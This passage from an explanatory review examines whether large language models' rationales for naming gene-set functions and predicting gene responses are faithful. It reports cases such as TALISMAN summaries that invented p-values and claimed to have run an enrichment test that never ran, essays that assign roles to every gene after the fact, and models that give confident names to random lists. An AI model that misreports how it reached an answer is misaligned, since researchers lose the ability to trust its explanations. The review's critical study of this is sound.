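Lists in which half of the genes have been replaced with random ones are a better test of the rationale. The remaining genes still share a function, so a good response would name it, lower the score and say which genes do not fit. If the rationale is the same as for the original list, it does not reflect the genes given. It also fails the test if it includes a role for every random gene, since the model would presumably assign roles to any genes.

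GPT-4's confidence fell significantly on the half-random lists. Enrichment analysis still returned significant terms for nearly all of them, which is reasonable because half of each list still belonged together. The researchers compared the confidence scores across the three versions but not the essays, so their result shows that the score depends on the list but leaves open whether the explanation does.

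### Which genes an essay mentions

Hu and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 300 gene clusters from experiments, for which no curator had supplied a correct answer. Of these, 126 came from drug-treated cells, 48 from virus infections and 126 from groups of interacting proteins in cancer. GPT-4 named 135 clusters (45%) and assigned the rest a confidence of zero. Enrichment analysis found a significant term for 229 clusters, but the term often covered few of the cluster's genes or applied to many genes outside it.

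The researchers therefore measured how specific each name was. For GPT-4 they used

specificity = (genes that the essay cites in support of the name) / (all genes in the cluster or in the closest Gene Ontology set)

When a specificity of at least 20% was required, 21 of GPT-4's names remained, compared with 4 from enrichment analysis. But enrichment analysis counts the supporting genes that a database links to the term, while the figure for GPT-4 counts those that its own essay links to the name. GPT-4's score therefore rises if its essay includes more genes, even when their connection to the name is weak.

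GPT-4 named one cluster of 16 proteins "regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligase (CRL) complexes", after the machinery that marks proteins for destruction. Hu and colleagues report that its essay connected all 16 proteins to this machinery, whereas the closest enriched term, "protein ubiquitination", covered only eight. The essay gives specific reasons for several families, such as the five KLHL proteins, which help the machinery recognise its targets. But six of the 16 proteins have either no individual explanation or only a tentative one. ANKRD39 and BTBD9 appear only in an opening list. According to the essay, the four WNK kinases "do not directly interact with CRL complexes" but may be linked to them indirectly, and Hu and colleagues call WNK1's connection speculative.

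GPT-4's essay on a cluster of 13 proteins in the preprint by Hu and colleagues was more candid about genes that did not fit. GPT-4 named the cluster "Endosomal sorting and trafficking", the movement of cargo through compartments inside the cell, with a confidence of 0.85. It stated that two genes did not fit and slightly lowered the score: renin, which helps control blood pressure, and SNRPA1, which helps process RNA. A faithful rationale should contain this kind of statement, which is easy to test by deleting the two genes and checking whether the score rises. Without that test, the statement may be only a reasonable guess, because the model wrote the score before giving this reason. The essay also included three poorly understood TMEM proteins because proteins of their general type often have roles in transport and signalling, a reason that would support many other names equally well.

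Models asked to rank a supplied list of candidate disease genes also left some out in up to 56% of cases, according to *The application of Large Language Models to the phenotype-based prioritization*. How well known a gene is probably affects how much it counts, since *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) found that a model ranked well-known genes higher when it could see their names. An essay that gives every gene a role may therefore hide the fact that the model based its name for the list on a few well-known genes.

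### Checking the sentences and citations

Four scientists reviewed 403 sentences from GPT-4's essays on 20 of the experimental clusters. They accepted a sentence only if they found published evidence for every fact in it within about ten minutes. They accepted 354 sentences (88%). Of the other 49 sentences, 15 put a gene in the wrong functional category and 34 speculated about what a gene does. For example, GPT-4 wrote that WDTC1 helps regulate the cell cycle and cell death, although its known role is in fat-cell development.

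A separate system added the citations after GPT-4 had written the essay. It took gene symbols and keywords from each paragraph, searched the PubMed database of biomedical papers, and had GPT-4 judge whether the top three abstracts supported the text. The reviewers found clear support in the title or abstract for 383 of the 489 citations (78%). Because the system chose the papers afterwards, even a good citation shows only that the literature supports the claim, not where the model got it.

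Hu and colleagues argue in their preprint that how a model produced an analysis may not matter much if the analysis is useful and its statements are well supported. After all, we judge human researchers by their arguments and evidence without seeing inside their minds.

That is reasonable for someone who wants a summary of what is known about each gene, but less convincing for someone deciding which theme to pursue in the laboratory. The WNK kinases and KLHL3 also regulate salt balance and blood pressure, so a model could instead write an accurate essay presenting the 16-protein cluster in those terms. Checking every sentence in both essays would not reveal why the model chose one theme over the other, or whether the other 11 proteins influenced the choice.

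### GeneAgent: checking claims against databases

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GeneAgent*, automated much of this checking. Their system runs on a version of GPT-4 from June 2023 and has access to 18 biological databases. It works in four stages:

1. GPT-4 drafts a name and an essay, using the prompt from Hu and colleagues.
2. The system turns the name into claims that it can check, for example that ERBB2, KRAS and four other genes are involved in a certain type of growth signalling. It looks up the genes in the databases and labels each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted.
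3. GPT-4 keeps or revises the name in light of this report and, if it revises the name, changes the essay to match. The system then splits the essay into claims and checks those, along with the name again.
4. GPT-4 uses the second report to write the final name and essay.

The researchers tested the system on 1,106 gene sets. For sets from the Gene Ontology, they disabled the tool that could look up the set's name there, and for sets from MSigDB, another public collection, they blocked the source database. The table shows the average similarity between the generated and reference names.

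| Source of the gene sets | Number of sets | GPT-4 alone | GeneAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene Ontology | 1,000 | 0.689 | 0.705 |
| Protein clusters in cancer | 50 | 0.708 | 0.761 |
| MSigDB | 56 | 0.722 | 0.736 |

The average gains are small, though the number of names with a similarity above 0.9 rose from 104 to 170. GeneAgent extracted 15,903 claims and judged 84% of them supported, 1% partially supported and 8% refuted, with no clear decision on most of the rest. At least one claim lacked full support in 794 of the gene sets, and GeneAgent revised its output for 703 of those sets. Human reviewers examined 132 claims from ten sets and agreed with 92% of GeneAgent's decisions.

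The reviewers judged whether each decision followed from the evidence the system had retrieved, so the 92% does not measure whether the databases were complete. Wang and colleagues report that GeneAgent sometimes rejected a correct name because its databases did not cover the function, or accepted a wrong one after consulting an unsuitable database.

More importantly, GeneAgent tests whether claims are true, not whether they influenced the choice of name. Suppose GPT-4 chose a growth-signalling name because it recognised KRAS and ERBB2, and its essay then described the roles of all six genes accurately. The databases would confirm every claim whether or not the other four genes had influenced the name.

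When the database reports lead to a revision, they do give some information about what caused the answer. For one set of genes from mouse melanoma cells, GPT-4 alone proposed "MAPK/ERK pathway regulation", while GeneAgent answered "Rap1 signaling pathway", which matches the reference name. KEGG, one of the databases GeneAgent can consult, has a pathway with that title, so the answer may well have come from a lookup. A reader would need the intermediate reports to find out, because the final essay could describe Rap1 signalling accurately without mentioning the change.

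GeneAgent queries its databases only after GPT-4 has written a draft. Other systems, including TALISMAN and the cGSA system in *Knowledge-guided Contextual Gene Set Analysis Using Large Language Models* (2025), give the model database text or enrichment results before it answers.

### A statistical test of the proposed function

A database can confirm only functions that its curators have recorded. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, developed a test that also works for functions that a model describes in its own words. It uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that point in similar directions, so the similarity between two embeddings a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

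similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The researchers had GPT-4o describe each human gene based on up to 40 sentences from published papers. An embedding model converted these descriptions, and the name and description of the proposed function, into numbers. The test then compared the function's similarity to the genes in the list with its similarity to the genes outside it. The null hypothesis was that the genes in the list are no more similar to the function than other genes are.

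A Mann–Whitney U test, which compares the ranks of the two groups, gives the p-value. With thousands of genes for comparison, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so the researchers also require a minimum effect size:

δ = P(inside > outside) − P(inside < outside)

Here "inside" is the similarity of a random gene from the list, and "outside" is the similarity of a random gene from elsewhere. A function passes if p is below 0.05 and δ is at least 0.147. Ignoring ties, this δ threshold requires the gene from the list to be the more similar of the two at least 57% of the time, which is a fairly low bar.

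With OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, the best embedding model overall, the correct function passed for 98.4% of 4,146 Gene Ontology processes and 96.0% of 2,438 standard pathways. Tan and colleagues call this sensitivity. They use "specificity" for how often the correct function ranked in the top 5% of all candidates, which was 84.3% of the time for Gene Ontology processes and 72.7% for the pathways. The term usually means the share of false hypotheses that a test rejects. For Gene Ontology processes, the top 5% includes roughly 207 candidates.

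The test was much less sensitive for gene sets that came from treating cells with drugs or altering their genes. Even the best embedding model detected the correct description for only 36.1% of them. The researchers attribute this to such lists mixing different processes and to their descriptions focusing on experimental conditions. The genes that respond to trametinib are a list of this kind, so if a proposed function failed the test, that would be weak evidence against it.

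### The model's confidence compared with the test

Tan and colleagues repeated the contamination experiment on a larger scale. They replaced genes in all 4,146 Gene Ontology sets with random ones, in steps of 5%, and asked GPT-4o for up to five functions each time. The model's average confidence fell only from 0.75 for the original sets to 0.69 for completely random ones. The share of its proposed functions that passed the statistical test fell from 83.2% to 43.2% when half the genes were random, and to 6.4% when all of them were.

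For the genes of "postsynaptic specialization organization", which concerns the receiving side of connections between nerve cells, GPT-4o proposed "Synapse Formation and Plasticity" with a confidence of 0.85. With half the genes replaced, it proposed "Neural Connectivity and Signal Transduction" with the same confidence, although the evidence was far weaker (the p-value rose from 2.5 × 10⁻²⁰ to 1.9 × 10⁻⁴). With only random genes, it still proposed five functions, with confidences between 0.50 and 0.70, and none passed the test.

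These results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that GPT-4 declined to name 87% of random sets, but Tan and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-4o, and a modified prompt that asked for up to five functions instead of one. GPT-4o returned at least 99% of the maximum possible number of functions at every level of contamination. The prompt may have encouraged it to name five, so the ability to reject a meaningless list may depend on the prompt as much as on the model.

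The statistical test is somewhat circular, because the model proposes functions after seeing the same genes that the test uses. A random list could therefore appear to support whatever functions the model proposed for it. The 6.4% pass rate for random lists suggests the problem is small on average.

Tan and colleagues released the method as a software package, DEGEmbedR, and applied it to 20 genes whose activity changed when breast cancer cells received the drug NECA. Enrichment analysis had found nothing significant for these genes. GPT-4o proposed five functions with confidences between 0.60 and 0.75, and three had p-values below 0.05: cell adhesion (0.00024), immune response (0.017) and growth signalling (0.024). The researchers did not correct for multiple tests in their benchmarks. If these p-values are also uncorrected, only cell adhesion stays below 0.05 after multiplying each by five,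 the number of functions tested.

A passing result means that the genes, as the literature describes them, fit the proposed function. This is evidence that the name is grounded in the list, but little evidence that the rationale is faithful, because the p-value would be the same whether the model had considered all 20 genes or recognised only two. A rationale with the mechanism backwards could also pass, since, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, similarity in meaning cannot distinguish a gene that activates a process from one that represses it.

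### Finding the genes behind the name

Training a model to reason before it names a function would at least put the explanation before the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this with small Llama models in *Gene-R1*. They had OpenAI's o1 write step-by-step reasoning for many gene sets and kept only the examples whose final name was close enough to the reference. They trained the models on these examples, then rewarded them for accurate names and for following the required format. Nothing in this process rewards reasoning for correctly reporting which genes mattered, so a chain of thought that reaches the right name through an irrelevant gene gets the same reward as one that reaches it through the important genes.

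Ross, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2026), in *SoftGene*, object that written explanations don't show concretely how particular genes lead to the name. Their system gives each gene a weight based on its protein sequences and passes the weighted combination to a language model. For a set of zinc transport genes, the highest weights went to two well-known zinc importers, which seems sensible.

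In a second, less reassuring example, the system named a gene set "negative regulation of cGMP biosynthetic process", whereas curators had named it "negative regulation of smooth muscle contraction". ADRB2 and ADRB3 were among the genes with the highest weights, but Ross and colleagues describe them as relaxing muscle through cAMP, a different signalling molecule, so their weights do not explain why cGMP appears in the name. The name also implies the opposite effect on contraction, because cGMP relaxes smooth muscle and making less of it would favour contraction. In addition, the language model receives a written summary of the genes from another model, and the weights do not measure that text's influence.

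Deleting genes would test both essays and weights more directly. For the 16-protein cluster, one could remove the four WNK kinases and ask GPT-4 for a name again, then repeat the test with four of the KLHL proteins removed instead. If the name changes only when the WNK kinases are missing, the essay was wrong about which genes mattered. If it changes in neither case, the remaining genes may be enough to suggest the same name, so one would have to remove larger groups to find out which genes the name depends on.

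## Summarising enrichment results supplied in the prompt

Researchers can put gene descriptions or enriched pathways in the prompt, instead of only a list of genes, and ask the model to turn them into a mechanism. Readers can then easily check whether the mechanism is grounded by comparing each statement with the supplied text. It is still hard to tell whether the mechanism is faithful, partly because the model may be able to infer one from the user's description of the experiment alone.

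### TALISMAN and its three inputs

*Gene Set Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Joachimiak, Caufield and colleagues, 2024) introduces TALISMAN, an early system of this kind, and tests it with GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These models are now old, but few later studies have varied the prompt's contents so directly.

The prompt's instructions were to "perform a term enrichment test" and to include only terms that were statistically over-represented. In the prompt's example, if one gene is involved in toe bone growth and another in finger development, then "digit development" would be enriched. The model had to write a summary, then a mechanism, then a list of enriched terms. The mechanism could therefore influence the terms, whereas each essay about a bare gene list was written after the name it justified.

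The researchers tried three inputs. One was the gene symbols alone. Another added narrative descriptions from RefSeq, a reference database of genes. The last added sentences that software generated from each gene's Gene Ontology annotations. If the text was too long for the model, TALISMAN cut off the end of each description, so large gene sets lost the most information.

They ran all three on 70 human gene sets of 3 to 200 genes, and on a copy of each set with 10% of the genes replaced by random ones. They then compared the model's terms with the ten most significant terms from a standard enrichment analysis.

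| Input | Top term found, GPT-3.5 | Top term found, GPT-4 | Terms that matched, GPT-3.5 | Terms that matched, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols only | 81.2% | 79.9% | 54.3% | 50.7% |
| Narrative descriptions | 74.0% | 75.7% | 51.7% | 47.1% |
| Gene Ontology summaries | 69.8% | 86.5% | 46.7% | 48.6% |

These figures are generous, because a broader or narrower version of the right term also counted. About half of the terms still matched none of the top ten, and many were not significant. GPT-3.5 did best when given only symbols. GPT-4 found the top term most often when given the ontology summaries, but those summaries contain words used in the answer. *When gene summaries reveal the answers* (2026) describes the same problem in a related task, where descriptions of genes often named the ontology terms that a program was supposed to predict from them.

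Later results on whether extra text helps are mixed. In their GeneAgent study, Wang and colleagues reran the TALISMAN prompt with GPT-4 on 56 gene sets. Of the terms GPT-4 produced, 56.0% were significant with gene symbols alone, compared with 68.8% with ontology summaries. *SciHorizon-GENE* (2026) found that supplying paper abstracts did not consistently improve answers about Gene Ontology terms, although it made the models' precision more similar.

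The most informative TALISMAN experiment was an early one that swapped the evidence. The researchers took genes involved in glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, and gave them descriptions of genes from an unrelated set, such as one for endocytosis, the uptake of material into cells. If the model had relied on its memory of the gene symbols, it should still have named glycolysis, but it summarised the swapped descriptions, whether these were narratives or ontology summaries. The researchers give no count of cases, but the result shows that a names-only control is not enough, because models that could often answer from symbols alone still followed the descriptions when the two disagreed.

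The output was also unstable. The researchers ran each prompt twice, changing only the marker at its end from three hash signs to three equals signs. They then divided the number of terms the two lists shared by the number of distinct terms across both. The highest average was 0.219, for GPT-4 with symbols only. Two lists of ten terms would score about that if they shared three or four. Replacing 10% of the genes would have a noticeable effect only if it changed the output by more than this variation between runs, and the paper gives no separate results for the altered copies.

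One published example includes the mechanisms GPT-4 wrote for 15 genes linked to sensory ataxia, a loss of coordination caused by faulty sensory nerves. GPT-4 wrote the same vague sentence about nervous system development and transport within cells whether it had the ontology summaries or only the gene symbols. With the narrative descriptions, it wrote about the myelin sheath that insulates nerve fibres, which agrees with the top result of the standard analysis, "myelination".

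### Describing a test that never ran

Some of TALISMAN's summaries included unrequested p-values that looked plausible but were invented. The models also invented p-values when the researchers asked for them. One response ended with a note that its terms were statistically over-represented and that cytoskeletal reorganisation had not been significant enough to include.

This is an unusually clear case of an unfaithful explanation, because the researchers could rule out the method the model said it used. The hypergeometric test needs the background genes and the number of them with each function. The prompt gave neither, and the model had no software to run the test. It may have had a rough sense of which functions are common, but using that is not the same as calculating a p-value.

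Joachimiak and colleagues nevertheless call the note partially correct, "but only by accident". Some of the genes do help organise the cytoskeleton, but too few for the term to be significant. A biologist who checked only the conclusion would have accepted an explanation that misreported where it came from. The prompt probably encouraged the error by instructing the model to perform a test that it had no means of performing.

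Current models can run statistical software, and a log shows whether they ran the test. Another solution is to run the test first and give the model the results.

### cGSA: enrichment first, then selection

Wang, Day and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-guided contextual gene set analysis with large language models*, take this second approach. Their system, cGSA, uses GPT-4o and works in four steps:

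1. Software divides the genes into clusters, using the STRING database of links between proteins. This prevents a few highly connected genes from dominating the results.
2. Enrichr, a standard enrichment tool, tests each cluster against pathway databases. The system keeps pathways with a p-value below 0.001.
3. The model screens these pathways against the user's description of the experiment. Its prompt includes the p-values, the overlapping genes and formal definitions of the pathways.
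4. The model picks the most representative pathway for each cluster, guided by the user's research objective and summaries of the genes. It also gives a relevance score from 0 to 10.

The system then searches PubMed for text that connects each chosen pathway with the research objective. Wang and colleagues call the resulting explanations transparent, but these explanations are fitted to a choice the model has already made. The same is true of the citations added to GPT-4's essays on bare gene lists.

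The researchers tested cGSA on 102 gene sets from 31 articles, with an average of 914 genes per set. The reference answers were the pathways highlighted in each article. The main score is the harmonic mean of the share of cGSA's pathways that match a reference pathway (a) and the share of reference pathways that cGSA finds (h).

score = 2ah / (a + h)

The score was 0.879 when a text similarity of 0.5 counted as a match, 5% better than Enrichr alone and 37% better than GPT-4o with only the gene list. Two experts who checked the matches by hand got a similar score of 0.850. But the threshold is low enough that different processes can count as matches. In an example from the 2025 preprint *Knowledge-guided Contextual Gene Set Analysis Using Large Language Models*, "focal adhesion" and "axon guidance" have a similarity of 0.57.

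Much of cGSA's advantage over Enrichr comes from returning a shorter list. Both found a similar share of the reference pathways, but cGSA returned an average of 15 pathways per gene set and Enrichr returned 107. The shorter list is useful to a biologist, but it also means that the most important step to explain is how the model selects pathways, since the enrichment analysis has already found most of the right ones.

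### Do the statistics or the user's description choose the pathway?

The model can select only from pathways that passed the p-value threshold. The prompt contains both their p-values and a description of the experiment, and either could determine which pathways the model selects.

When the researchers removed the clustering step from cGSA, the model received enrichment results for the whole gene list, and the score fell by 12.5%. For genes from a pancreatic tumour, this version named the complement system, a part of the immune response, and three variants of KRAS signalling. With clustering, cGSA named KRAS signalling, mTORC1 signalling and oxidative phosphorylation. The change in the enrichment results therefore changed the pathways the model named, although removing clustering also changed how many groups it had to summarise.

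In another test, the researchers kept the description the same and replaced half or all of the genes with random ones. The average relevance score was 8.31 for the original sets, 6.79 for the half-random sets and 0.64 for the fully random sets, so the model took the genes into account. But the half-random sets still averaged well above 5.5, which Wang and colleagues treat as moderately relevant.

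The evidence about the description is weaker. The researchers shortened or expanded it, from "pancreatic neuroendocrine" to a phrase about aggressive and nonaggressive subtypes of such tumours, and the score stayed between 0.871 and 0.880. All versions named the same disease, so this shows only that the wording mattered little. They did not try an empty or false description. The comparison methods received no description, but they also lacked cGSA's other steps, so their lower scores do not isolate the description's effect.

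The choice of reference answers makes this gap more serious. The articles' authors selected those pathways from much longer lists, knowing what they were studying. A model that picks whatever best suits the description could agree with them for the same reason, even if it paid little attention to the statistics. Scores were similar for articles published before and during 2024, which makes it less likely that GPT-4o had memorised the articles, but the model and the authors could still share a preference for pathways that fit the subject of the study.

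In the trametinib example, suppose the table lists both MAPK signalling and the cell cycle, each with a p-value below 0.001. A user who describes "melanoma cells treated with a MEK inhibitor" has nearly named the MAPK pathway. To test whether this description determined the model's choice of pathway, one could keep the table the same but describe the cells as starved of nutrients. If the model switched from MAPK signalling to the cell cycle, the description would have determined the choice. A rationale that cited only the p-value for MAPK signalling would then be grounded in the table but would omit the description's role.

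### BIOME-Bench: writing the mechanism for a given pathway

*BIOME-Bench* does not ask the model to choose a pathway. Wei and colleagues assume that enrichment analysis has already identified one, and they give the model the pathway's name, a short description of it and a list of altered molecules. The prompt contains no p-values or competing pathways. The model must write a mechanism that connects the molecules.

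The benchmark has 1,347 such cases across human, mouse and rat pathways. A language model produced each reference mechanism from the abstract of a published paper, and the molecules come from the same abstract. Almost every molecule in the list therefore belongs in the answer, whereas a real experiment would also return many that do not.

One case concerns osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone. The prompt lists a drug that blocks the enzyme SGK1, along with SGK1, STAT3 (dephosphorylated), MYCL (reduced), CTSK (transcription promoted) and NFATC1. In the reference mechanism, SGK1 activates STAT3, which raises MYCL, which switches on CTSK. Blocking SGK1 should therefore reduce CTSK, but the prompt lists CTSK transcription as promoted. The states of STAT3 and MYCL come from drug-treated cells, while that of CTSK seems to describe the normal pathway. A model would have to reinterpret part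 of the evidence to reproduce the reference, and could go wrong if it took every listed state literally.

Wei and colleagues tested ten models and used Qwen3-32B as the judge. GPT-5.2 scored 4.58 out of 5 for causal reasoning and 4.69 for factuality, but its mechanisms covered only 37.5% of the interactions in the published mechanisms, the lowest share of any model. Qwen3-32B covered the most, 45.4%, but had the lowest score for causal reasoning, 3.26. These results suggest that a mechanism can seem well reasoned and still differ considerably from the published one.

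In a separate task, the models had to name the relation between two molecules, such as "activates" or "phosphorylates", and the best model was right 55.4% of the time. The models often replaced the vague label "regulates" with "activates" or "inhibits", which adds a direction that the reference does not give. The same substitution in a longer explanation would make a mechanism sound more certain than the evidence supports.

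The researchers also tested the judge by inserting errors into the reference answers, and the average score it gave fell from 4.89 to 2.82. This is good evidence that the judge detects wrong molecules and relations. The test does not show whether the models used their input, because the researchers did not alter the prompts. The study also has no version without the list of molecules, which would show how much a model can write from the pathway's name alone. These cases have no separate answer to compare with the explanation, unlike the prediction tasks of Kim and colleagues, where pathway information accompanies a question about a measured change in one gene.

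### Condensing redundant terms and tracing their sources

Enrichment tables often list the same genes under many names, as with the three KRAS variants. *GeneInsight* (Chin, Chen and Lassmann, 2026) describes a system that condenses such lists and records their sources. It retrieves STRING's annotations for each gene and groups those with similar meanings. A language model turns representative annotations from each group into a theme. The system then ranks the themes by how strongly they overlap with the gene list, compared with random lists of similar size.

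The system then regroups the themes several times and keeps those that most consistently represent their group. The model arranges these themes under headings, and the final report links each one to the annotations it is based on.

The researchers checked whether the summaries preserved the content of the source terms by measuring how similar each summary was in meaning to its terms. The results were stable for summaries of 25, 50, 75 and 100 terms, and a second similarity measure agreed closely with the first. Such measures can detect a missing theme but, like the embedding test of Tan and colleagues, may miss a reversed mechanism.

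The links are more useful for checking a particular claim. The software records which annotations belong to a theme, so the reader does not have to rely on the model to list its sources. Still, a link shows only that an annotation was available to the model, not that the model used it. Chin and colleagues warn that they cannot eliminate over-interpretation and advise users to compare each summary with its sources.

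In *Automated Enrichment Analysis with GraphRAG*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured how often summaries go beyond their sources. They split the reports of three systems into claims and had a second language model judge whether the evidence given to each system supported its claims. They call the supported share "faithfulness", but it measures whether claims are grounded in the evidence.

| System | Claims per report | Supported claims per report | Average share supported |
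|---|---|---|---|
| GBOR-RAG (their own) | 9.4 | 8.2 | 90% |
| GeneAgent | 19.9 | 13.9 | 71% |
| MAPA | 20.5 | 5.8 | 29% |

GBOR-RAG had the highest share of supported claims partly because it made half as many claims, and GeneAgent's reports contained more supported claims in total. The prompt supported less than a third of MAPA's claims. However, *Leveraging Large Language Models for Redundancy-Aware Pathway Analysis and Deep Biological Interpretation*, which introduced MAPA, reports that human experts found MAPA's annotations as good as those of experts. The two evaluations used different data, but together they suggest that text can satisfy specialists even when its prompt doesn't support most of its claims. The unsupported claims may well be true, since the model can add facts from memory.

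### Which studies changed the evidence

None of these studies changed an enrichment table and then checked whether the mechanism in the rationale changed with it. Several changed a different part of the input or examined only part of the output.

| System or benchmark | Change to the model's input | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|
| TALISMAN | Gene descriptions from unrelated genes | Functions named in the summary |
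| cGSA | Enrichment of the whole list instead of clusters | Accuracy of the pathways |
| cGSA | Random genes | Relevance score |
| BIOME-Bench | None | Quality of the mechanism |
| GeneInsight | None to test the rationale | Similarity of the summary to its source terms |
| GBOR-RAG | Addition of published articles | Quality of the text |

*scPilot* (2026), which uses language models to analyse single-cell data, comes close to testing this in a related task, predicting which genes control which others. Its developers randomised the Gene Ontology annotations given to the models. Performance fell, especially in smaller models, so the predictions depended on the annotations. This result does not show whether the models' accompanying reasoning reported that dependence.

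A more complete test would swap the table and the description of the experiment separately, and record both the chosen pathway and the reason given for it. It would also repeat the unchanged prompt several times, because TALISMAN's output varied so much when only an end marker changed. The software package *LLM-PathwayCurator* can already do some of this. It can replace the study context, for example breast cancer with lung cancer, and randomly remove genes that support a pathway. It then uses fixed rules, not the language model, to reject or withhold claims that are fragile under these changes. Researchers could use the same changes to test a model's rationale if they also recorded which evidence it cited before and after each one.

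## Plausible explanations for gene responses that models predict poorly

Unlike most summaries of enrichment results, a prediction about one gene can be checked against an existing experimental measurement. A researcher gives the model a cell line, a perturbation such as a drug, and a gene. The model must predict whether the perturbation changes the gene's activity in those cells and explain why. The measurement shows whether the prediction is right, however convincing the explanation is. For example, it is easy to predict whether trametinib changes DUSP6 activity in A375 cells, because DUSP6 activity depends on the signalling pathway that the drug blocks. Most perturbation-gene pairs in the published benchmarks have no such obvious link.

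### PerturbQA and SUMMER

*Contextualizing Biological Perturbation Experiments Through Language* (Wu, Littman and colleagues, 2025) introduced PerturbQA, a benchmark for this task. Its data come from experiments on four human cell lines, in which researchers reduced the activity of one gene at a time (a knockdown) and measured the activity of the other genes in each cell. The knockdowns in the test questions do not appear in the training data. In one task, the model predicts whether a gene's activity changed, and in another, whether it rose or fell. Databases record a physical interaction for only about 3% of the gene pairs in the test set, and any shared annotation for about 20%, so a model can't look up most of the answers.

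The same paper presents a method called SUMMER, short for "summarize, retrieve, and answer". A language model first condenses database entries into two summaries of each gene, one about what knocking it down might affect and one about what might affect it. Software then retrieves up to 15 related pairs from the training data, with their measured outcomes. Finally, a small model, Llama 3 8B, works through guiding questions, such as which retrieved knockdown most resembles the one in question, and then answers. The rationale therefore comes before the answer and could influence it.

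Wu and colleagues score the methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They calculate AUROC separately for each responding gene and then average the results, because some genes, such as those involved in stress, respond to many perturbations.

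| Method | Did the gene change? | Did it rise or fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Gene summaries and step-by-step reasoning, without retrieved outcomes | 0.48–0.51 | 0.45–0.53 |
| Average of the retrieved outcomes, without a language model | 0.55–0.64 | 0.50 |
| SUMMER | 0.58–0.61 | 0.62–0.69 |

The ranges cover five datasets. A model that had descriptions of both genes and reasoned about how they might be connected did no better than guessing. For predicting whether a gene changed, most of the signal came from the retrieved outcomes, and averaging them worked nearly as well as SUMMER. The results for direction of change are better evidence that the language model contributes, because averaging the outcomes gave no signal there and SUMMER did clearly better than chance.

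The rationales contained errors that AUROC doesn't measure. Wu and colleagues read 300 of them and found that the model often got the causal direction wrong. For instance, if gene C acts on both A and B, knocking down B should not change A, but the model may predict a change because all three are related. In one published output, about whether knocking down AARS2 changes AAK1, the model wrote that knocking down AARS2 does not affect SPHK1 or PTCD1, but the retrieved cases for those two genes concerned knockdowns of MTIF2 and CLPX. The model also listed AAK1 among the genes that AARS2 does not affect, so it presented the answer to the question as an observation.

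PerturbQA also has a version of the gene-naming task, for clusters of genes that behaved alike in an experiment. A molecular biologist compared SUMMER's descriptions of 25 clusters with the top results of enrichment analysis and found SUMMER's more informative for 21. But only 18 of the descriptions captured the same biology as an earlier expert annotation. The others tended to be vague. For example, SUMMER named one cluster "Regulators of Cellular Homeostasis and Signaling", which could describe many clusters, while experts had labelled it "NFkB signaling".

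### VCWorld

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach to drugs in *VCWorld*, using measurements of how 348 drug treatments affected five cancer cell lines. Their system retrieves past cases that resemble the question, including some in which the gene changed and some in which it did not. A language model, mainly Gemini 2.5 Flash, receives these cases along with descriptions of the drug, gene and cell line. They call VCWorld a "white-box simulator" because it writes out a chain of reasoning that a person can check.

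With Gemini, VCWorld was right about whether a gene changed for 61% to 71% of the pairs, depending on the cell line. Its accuracy was lowest for PANC-1 cells, where always answering yes would have done better because 66% of the test pairs were positive, meaning the gene changed. VCWorld's AUROC over all pairs was between 0.42 and 0.52, about the same as guessing. It did well on a different measure that concentrates on the positive pairs, and Wei and colleagues put more weight on that measure. They argue that AUROC is too optimistic when positives are rare, but positives made up 46% to 66% of their test pairs.

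Accuracy averaged 68% with chain of thought and 59% without it, which suggests that the written reasoning influenced at least some answers.

The main worked example in the VCWorld paper concerns larotrectinib, a cancer drug that blocks growth receptors called TRKs, and the gene MKI67. The model predicted a change, mainly because afatinib, which blocks a different family of growth receptors, had changed the same gene. The prediction is probably right, since laboratory studies published in 2022 and 2024 had found that larotrectinib lowers the protein that MKI67 encodes. But MKI67 is a general marker of dividing cells, and the model's text lists four other drugs that changed it, including cytarabine, which damages DNA, and rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug. Given that list, a change is a good guess for almost any drug, and the resemblance to afatinib may have been irrelevant.

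In another published example, the question was whether tofacitinib, which blocks an immune signalling pathway, changes the iron-storage gene FTH1. All ten retrieved cases concerned FTH1. Of the five drugs the model selected as most similar to tofacitinib, two had changed the gene and three had not. In its reasoning, the model wrote that the examples gave no direct evidence, but a few lines later it called the link clear because the pathway affects inflammation and inflammation affects iron.

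### Scoring well without considering the drug

In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations come with good predictions. They gave six small or low-cost models VCWorld-style prompts covering 265 new drugs in C32 cells, another melanoma line. Of the 74,642 drug–gene pairs, 29.0% were positive. Mistral 7B answered about three-quarters of the questions, and 92.1% of its answers were yes.

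Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model asked for a mechanism can nearly always find one, and then treats it as evidence that the gene changed. But a drug may well have a biological connection to a gene without measurably changing the gene's activity in a particular cell line. Not every model predicted changes too often. The two Qwen3.5 models predicted them at about the true rate, and GPT-5.4 mini predicted them too rarely.

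They also built a baseline that ignores the drug altogether. It gives each gene a score equal to the share of training drugs that changed it:

π(g) = (training drugs that changed gene g) / (training drugs with a recorded outcome for gene g)

A baseline that gives every new drug the same score for a given gene had an AUROC of 0.99 over all pairs, higher than any of the prompted models.

| Predictor | Share of "yes" answers | AUROC over all pairs | Average AUROC within a gene |
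|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 92.1% | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 80.2% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 54.2% | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 29.3% | 0.83 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 26.8% | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.3% | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Gene frequency alone | – | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Yuan and colleagues multiply each model's AUROC by the share of questions it answered. This penalises abstaining, but it also means that a model that guesses scores below 0.5 if it skips any questions. The table shows the scores divided by that share, so 0.5 means guessing in every row.

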